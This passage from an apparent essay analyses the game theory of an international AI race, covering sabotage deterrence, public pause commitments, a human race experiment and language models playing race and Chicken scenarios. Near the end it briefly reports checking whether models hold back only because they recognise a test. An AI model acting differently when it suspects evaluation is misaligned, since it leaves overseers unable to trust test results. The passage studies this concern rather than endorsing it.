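Some proposals for AI rely on a more visible danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which it compares to nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

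Extending the running example shows when such a threat would work. Suppose side 1 races while side 2 pauses, and side 2 can attack side 1's project. The attack succeeds with probability s, in which case both sides get a payoff of 5, as in a mutual pause. Whether or not it succeeds, the attack lowers each side's payoff by e on average, through retaliation or the chance of a wider war.

Side 1 expects 7 − 2s − e from racing, so the threat deters it if e is above 2(1 − s). Side 2 expects 1 + 4s − e from attacking and 1 from doing nothing, so it would carry out the threat only if e is below 4s.

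| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Deters the racer if e is above | Rival would attack if e is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3.6 |

If the attack has a 50% chance of success, it has to be dangerous enough to deter side 1 but not so dangerous that side 2 would refuse to launch it. If the chance of success is below one in three, no value of e meets both conditions. Side 2 would then have to commit in advance to an attack it would rather not make, or rely on the possibility that a crisis would get out of control.

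If both sides can convincingly threaten to sabotage a rival that races, neither races and no sabotage happens. If only one side can, it is free to race and its rival has to yield. Each side then has a strong reason to protect its own data centres and find weaknesses in the other's. If both protect themselves well enough, sabotage becomes less likely to succeed and the threat stops working for either side.

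A threat of sabotage can also fail in a game that isn't Chicken. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Philip Root of RAND, presents a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China actually sabotage each other, although their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root finds that AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated interaction and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems.

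The two pictures differ in whether sabotage has consequences for the state that carries it out. A state that could hack a rival's laboratory secretly and without consequences would have no reason to wait until the rival made a bid for dominance. Deterrence requires that sabotage be unpleasant enough that states hold it in reserve, and that the target know what would provoke it.

#### Uncertainty, speed and fear

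In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about where the danger of war would come from. Kreps thinks it lies in a long period before AGI when states can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. She suggests a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to keep up.

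Kreps's point about uncertainty fits Powell's finding that crises happen when the balance of resolve is unclear, but it supports transparency more than speed. A fast race doesn't necessarily reveal how much risk each state would accept, and Nalebuff's result implies that a shorter crisis isn't safer. That result depends on each side noticing when the danger exceeds what it would accept, and a side that skips its safety tests, as in the corner-cutting Brundage describes, won't notice.

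Fearon's chapter argues that AGI won't make a nuclear-armed rival safe to attack or invade. If so, coming second is less terrible than many people fear, so S is higher and both sides' resolve is lower. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. If a government wrongly believed that yielding would mean losing its nuclear deterrent, and so put S at −1 instead of 1, its resolve would rise from 0.67 to 0.89. Successful sabotage would also be worth 6 to it instead of 4.

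Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects into three groups: making attacks unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and rewarding those who don't attack. Retaliation is difficult if nobody can tell who attacked, as may happen with hacking or covert sabotage. In the table above, an attacker that expects to escape blame faces a lower e, so it is more willing to attack.

Other researchers at RAND want to avoid relying on these threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

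Resilience makes yielding less painful. If it raised S from 1 to 3 for one side, that side's resolve would fall from 0.67 to 0.44 and its gain from sabotage would fall from 4 to 2. That side would be less likely to start a war and more likely to be the one that pauses. Both effects are welcome to anyone mainly worried about catastrophe, but a government might dislike that preparing to come second makes that outcome more likely.

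### Public statements about slowing down

Company heads and politicians often say in public whether they would slow down. Such a statement works as a commitment if rivals notice it, believe it and expect the speaker to suffer for going back on it. Rivals will almost certainly notice what the head of a leading AI company says, but it's less clear how much the speaker would suffer for going back on it.

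Hassabis and Amodei may well have meant it when they spoke in favour of a joint pause in January 2026, but their words alone shouldn't convince a suspicious rival. In Chicken, a developer that planned to race would say the same thing, because it gets 7 if its rival believes it and pauses, and −2 if both race.

With the payoffs in the example, a promise to pause would be believable if the penalty for breaking it were more than 2, the same threshold as for liability. This is smaller than the penalty of 3 needed to make a threat to race believable, but it has to apply to both sides.

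Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown isn't a commitment to pause either, because it leaves him free to continue if others don't listen. As in the war of attrition, whether the call helps him depends on whether the danger ends when one side stops.

Donald Trump has repeatedly said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He would find it embarrassing to accept second place after that, so the slogan commits him to some extent to not yielding. It also implies that the payoff for second place is very small. Companies and policymakers who fear that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China are making a similar claim. A rival has reason to discount such claims, because a side that wanted others to yield would make them whether or not they were true.

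Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries of a related promise, that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One way is to "tie hands" by promising this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. They doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but they may no longer be able to if AI has made the United States much more powerful.

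The reward for breaking the promise may also grow. Suppose a side that promises to pause faces a penalty of 3 for breaking its promise. When the prize is worth 10, the penalty is enough, because the side would gain only 2 by racing against a pausing rival. If the prize rises to 15, the side would gain 3.5, and the penalty is no longer enough. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, since governments change and power may change the people who hold it. A developer's promise has the same weakness if its board can replace the person who made it.

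They also consider foreclosure guarantees, measures that would make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. For a pause, such a measure would stop a developer from training new systems even if it wanted to, perhaps by giving outsiders control over part of its computing power. This reverses Schelling's burned bridge, since the developer gives up the option to race instead of the option to pause. A developer that did this alone would lose the race to its rival, so it would want the arrangement to take effect only once its rival had accepted the same one.

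The employees who petitioned American labs for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 could make it harder for those labs to break a promise to pause. Unlike voters, they know a lot about what their company is doing, and they would be expensive to lose. But their pressure would work only on their own employers, and a competitor in China would have no comparable reason to keep its side of the agreement.

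## What people and language models do in these games

The predictions so far mostly assume that players work out their best responses, but people often don't. Economists have tested two of the less intuitive predictions on people playing for money. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) changed one player's payoff in a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. In theory only the opponent should have behaved differently, but both players did. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had people play hawk-dove. Play came close to the mixed equilibrium when everyone belonged to one population, but moved towards a one-sided equilibrium when there were two populations that met only each other. This fits the argument that two identifiable sides drift away from the mixed equilibrium.

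Neither experiment involved AI, but more recent ones present the game as an AI race or use language models as players.

### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online each ran a company racing against one rival. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe development also paid 1.4 points more per round than safe, whatever the rival did.

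Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, which could hit only a player who won or tied and wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A loser kept the points from each round.

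We can see what kind of game this is by limiting each player to two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. The payoffs below follow from the published formulas. R, T, S and P have their usual meanings, with unsafe development counting as racing.

| Maximum risk | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
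| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

When the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%, the game is a coordination game, with one equilibrium where both players are always safe and another where both are always unsafe. No level of maximum risk makes it Chicken, because players would have to prefer being unsafe against a safe rival, which requires a risk below 52%, and also prefer being safe against an unsafe rival, which requires a risk above 92%.

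In this experiment, unsafe development endangers only the player who chooses it, so someone who stays safe while the rival races loses the prize without preventing a shared disaster. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would give way to a racing rival to avoid a catastrophe, though it does provide some evidence about who takes risks when one player is ahead.

Real participants could also mix safe and unsafe rounds, which makes a player who is always safe easy to exploit, even when the danger is high. Against such a player, a rival can be unsafe once and safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single unsafe round carries a 10% chance of a setback. The rival's expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie.

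A player can also do better by finishing second. When the maximum risk is 90% and the rival is always unsafe, a player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind with 16.6 points. The winner's expected score is 11.8 after allowing for the setback.

### How people responded to the risk

The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would choose the safe option more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk would influence how often they chose the unsafe one. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in an earlier gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race.

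The equal rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's equilibria, which switch from unsafe to safe play between those two levels. The table similarly implies that, at 90%, a player choosing between always safe and always unsafe should choose always safe unless they are at least 97% sure that the rival will be always unsafe.

People chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10%, doing so 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group that faced a maximum risk of 60%.

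Both players in a pair always had the same maximum risk, so the experiment could show only what happens when the risk rises for both. Even a clear effect would not have tested the mixed equilibrium's odd prediction about a change in one side's risk.

### Leaders and laggards

The strongest pattern in the main analysis was imitation. Players who had just been safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development next if their rival had just been unsafe. In a supplementary analysis that allowed for each pair's overall level of unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore arise because some pairs played unsafe more often overall.

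Imitation makes sense in a stag hunt and is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where people use it to reward and punish. It would be a mistake in a single round of Chicken, because the best response to a racer is to pause.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less clear and depends on what happened in the previous round. The figures below are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's fullest model.

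| Previous round | Change in the odds of being unsafe for each step a player is ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both players had been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to be unsafe, as the title suggests. After a round in which a player had been unsafe, that player was more likely to be unsafe again when ahead than when behind. The −26% is significant at the usual 5% level only if the model also accounts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, an effect this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The other three figures each combine several uncertain estimates.

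The researchers looked for these patterns after their registered hypotheses had failed. They call the analysis exploratory and warn against reading the associations as causal. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, analysed the same human data and did find that players who were ahead tended to be less unsafe. Whether this pattern appears seems to depend on what else the analysis takes into account.

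One difficulty is that players were not put in the lead at random. Players usually get ahead by being unsafe, so many leaders were already inclined to take risks. Pham and colleagues report that winners in the human data were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

The rules also give laggards a reason to be unsafe even if they don't fear falling behind. A player who is going to lose anyway gains 1.4 points from each unsafe round and risks nothing. A leader whose lead is secure gains the same 1.4 points but has much more to lose. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one more unsafe round adds 10 percentage points to the leader's chance of losing about 110 points, which is an average loss of about 11 points.

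In the KU Leuven model, too, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because the laggard has less to lose. The experiment gives this idea weak support, but in it a laggard who stays behind is completely safe. If a catastrophe would hit both sides, as Chicken assumes, the laggard would also have a good reason to be careful.

### The same race between language models

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the race, each against copies of itself. This gave 60 player histories per model to compare with the 340 from people.

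| Players | Share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Models from the same developer can differ greatly, as the two from OpenAI do. GPT-5.4-nano comes very close to the human average without necessarily playing like a person. Pham and colleagues tested how well five facts about the race predicted each player's next move. For people, the rival's previous move mattered most, making up 48% of the total influence, while GPT-5.4-nano had no strong predictor. The strongest predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, the rival's previous move for Claude Sonnet 5, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

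People also differed from each other much more than copies of one model did. A program that grouped similar histories found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three. A simulation using a single model would therefore miss most of the variety among people, even if its average matched theirs.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. In some of these, they added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to gamble. The table gives the share of GPT-5-nano's choices that were unsafe, where a leader is a player in first place or tied for it.

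| Executive's appetite for risk | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not described | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Low | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Medium | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| High | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano takes more risks when it is behind. With a medium or high appetite for risk, it takes more when it is ahead. A sentence in the prompt can thus reverse the answer to the question of who restrains. (GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time in these races wherever it stood, if the prompt did not describe the executive.)

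#### Whether the models understand the race

A model can give a valid answer in every round without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from the earlier moves only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

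The model's choices also depended on details that should not matter. In one test the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and told the same game through several stories. Six of the comparisons with a plain version of the game showed a change in behaviour when P meant safe, and none did when Q meant safe. The researchers caution that this test was not perfectly balanced, and that the model had failed the accompanying comprehension check.

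Larger models may well follow the race better, but a low rate of unsafe choices is not enough to show that a model avoids them because of the danger. It may just be choosing the option with the word "safe" in it.

### Language models in Chicken

Cobben and colleagues tested language models on a benchmark that includes 379 Chicken scenarios. Each scenario has two stories of about 300 words, one for each side, which describe the consequences in words and don't mention payoffs or game theory. A model reads each side's story separately and recommends an action for that side without seeing its answer for the other side. The two recommendations together determine the outcome.

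On average across 15 models, both sides held back in 77% of the scenarios, and exactly one did in 13%. Most of the remaining 10% were presumably crashes, although this figure also includes answers the researchers couldn't interpret. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Both hold back | One holds back | Both press on, or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 1% | 2% |
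| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |

Most of these language models hold back much more often than the theory predicts. Both sides holding back isn't an equilibrium in Chicken, and in the mixed equilibrium of the running example it happens only 36% of the time.

The models seem to hold back in Chicken because of the danger of a crash. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemmas, where a side does worst by holding back alone, both sides held back in only 47% of scenarios. Four of the models also mentioned preventing a catastrophe more often in their written reasoning for Chicken than for any other game.

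The moral tone of the stories does not fully explain the restraint either. Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave the models only a table of payoffs with two neutrally labelled actions. Mutual restraint almost disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken the average score for choosing the best joint outcome rose by 2 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose by 38 points, while that of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, fell by 47.

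#### Which model gives way

In each scenario, the same model reads two stories that are close to mirror images, so it will usually give the same advice for both. This design makes it rare for the two sides to act differently, which is the most interesting outcome in Chicken.

Claude 4.5 Opus almost always recommends holding back, while Qwen3 8B may recommend pressing on in more than half of the scenarios. If one rival followed Claude 4.5 Opus and the other followed Qwen3 8B, the rival using Qwen3 8B would often press on, and the other would almost always hold back when it did. Which side held back could then depend on which model each had consulted, whatever the two sides had at stake.

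#### What a promise to hold back does

The most useful result for an AI race is that models crashed more often in Chicken when they were told that the other party had said or agreed it would hold back. In some runs with six of the models, Cobben and colleagues added to the prompt that the other party had sent a private message saying so, and in others that it had signed a binding contract to do so. Messages and contracts were meant to help the sides cooperate in most of the benchmark's games, but in Chicken crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

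The theory predicts this. A side that expects its rival to pause does best by racing, so a promise to pause encourages the rival to race, and a contract does so more reliably than a message. The models that raced were choosing the best response to what they had been told, and they crashed because the researchers had told both sides the same thing.

The crash rate is therefore partly an artefact. Both sides pressed on in 38% of the contract runs, which a binding contract would have prevented. With such a contract, many of those crashes would have been one-sided outcomes, in which the side that made the promise paused and its rival pressed on.

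A trusted mediator who privately advised each side what to do worked much better, raising the share of scenarios with the best joint outcome by an average of 31 percentage points across all six games in the benchmark. The mediator advised each model on its own action but did not guarantee the rival's, so the model had less incentive to exploit the other side.

### A loss-averse player against a calculating one

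People and AI systems might also play against each other. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) studies this with simulated learners rather than real people or language models. The simulated AI maximises its expected payoff, while the simulated human follows prospect theory. In this model from behavioural economics, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

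Waldner and colleagues describe this as an early framework for analysis, not a prediction of what people will do. They take from earlier work the result that if players judge outcomes against what they expect to get in equilibrium, the pure equilibria stay the same but the mixed ones can change considerably. The one-sided equilibria of Chicken would therefore survive, though loss aversion could still affect which of them the players reach.

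In a simplified version of the running example, side 1 is a person who feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains, a typical estimate from experiments, and counts any payoff below zero as a loss. The −2 from a mutual race then feels like −4.5. Side 1's critical risk falls from 0.4 to 2/7.5, or about 0.27, while that of side 2, a calculating machine, stays at 0.4. Risk dominance would now select the equilibrium in which the person pauses and the machine races.

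In the mixed equilibrium, the person would race as often as before, and the machine would race 27% of the time instead of 40%. Goeree and Holt's result gives some reason to doubt that the person's behavior would stay the same, since people in their experiment did respond to a change in their own payoff.

### From players to states and firms

The people in the race experiment were competing for a £2 prize. At worst, a participant could lose a few pounds of winnings, and nobody else would have suffered. A government deciding whether to race would have much more to lose, as well as advisers and months to think, so it might be more careful than someone in a 20-minute online study. But it might also face pressure from voters, investors or generals, which the participants didn't. It isn't obvious whether governments would be more or less careful overall, so the percentages shouldn't be applied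 to them.

People's weak response to the risk level may carry over better to AI developers. The participants saw their own risk of a setback on the screen in every round, yet the group facing a maximum of 90% behaved much like the group facing a maximum of 60%. AI developers have only vague and disputed estimates of the danger, and they are unlikely to respond to those more precisely than the participants did to an exact number.

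The experiment was easier than reality in another respect, because each participant saw what the rival had just done. A developer may not know how much testing a competitor has skipped, so if imitation drives unsafe development, the developer might copy what it wrongly believes its rival is doing.

Prompted language models are poor substitutes for states and firms. Their choices vary less than people's and can change with a single sentence in the game's description or the letter used to label an option. A model playing a cautious company also has no real obligations to investors.

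The results are more direct evidence about the models themselves. Governments and companies may ask a model for advice in a crisis, and the Chicken scenarios are fairly close to that situation. However, the models may hold back only because they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten models for signs of such recognition, and it found them in 0.34% of cases. That is reassuring, though a model might recognise a test without writing it down.

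Such findings also go out of date quickly. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of their study to check whether the answers were stable, they could run only 13 of the 15 models because the developers had already withdrawn the other two. One of those was Grok 4.1 Fast, which was among the models most likely to press on.
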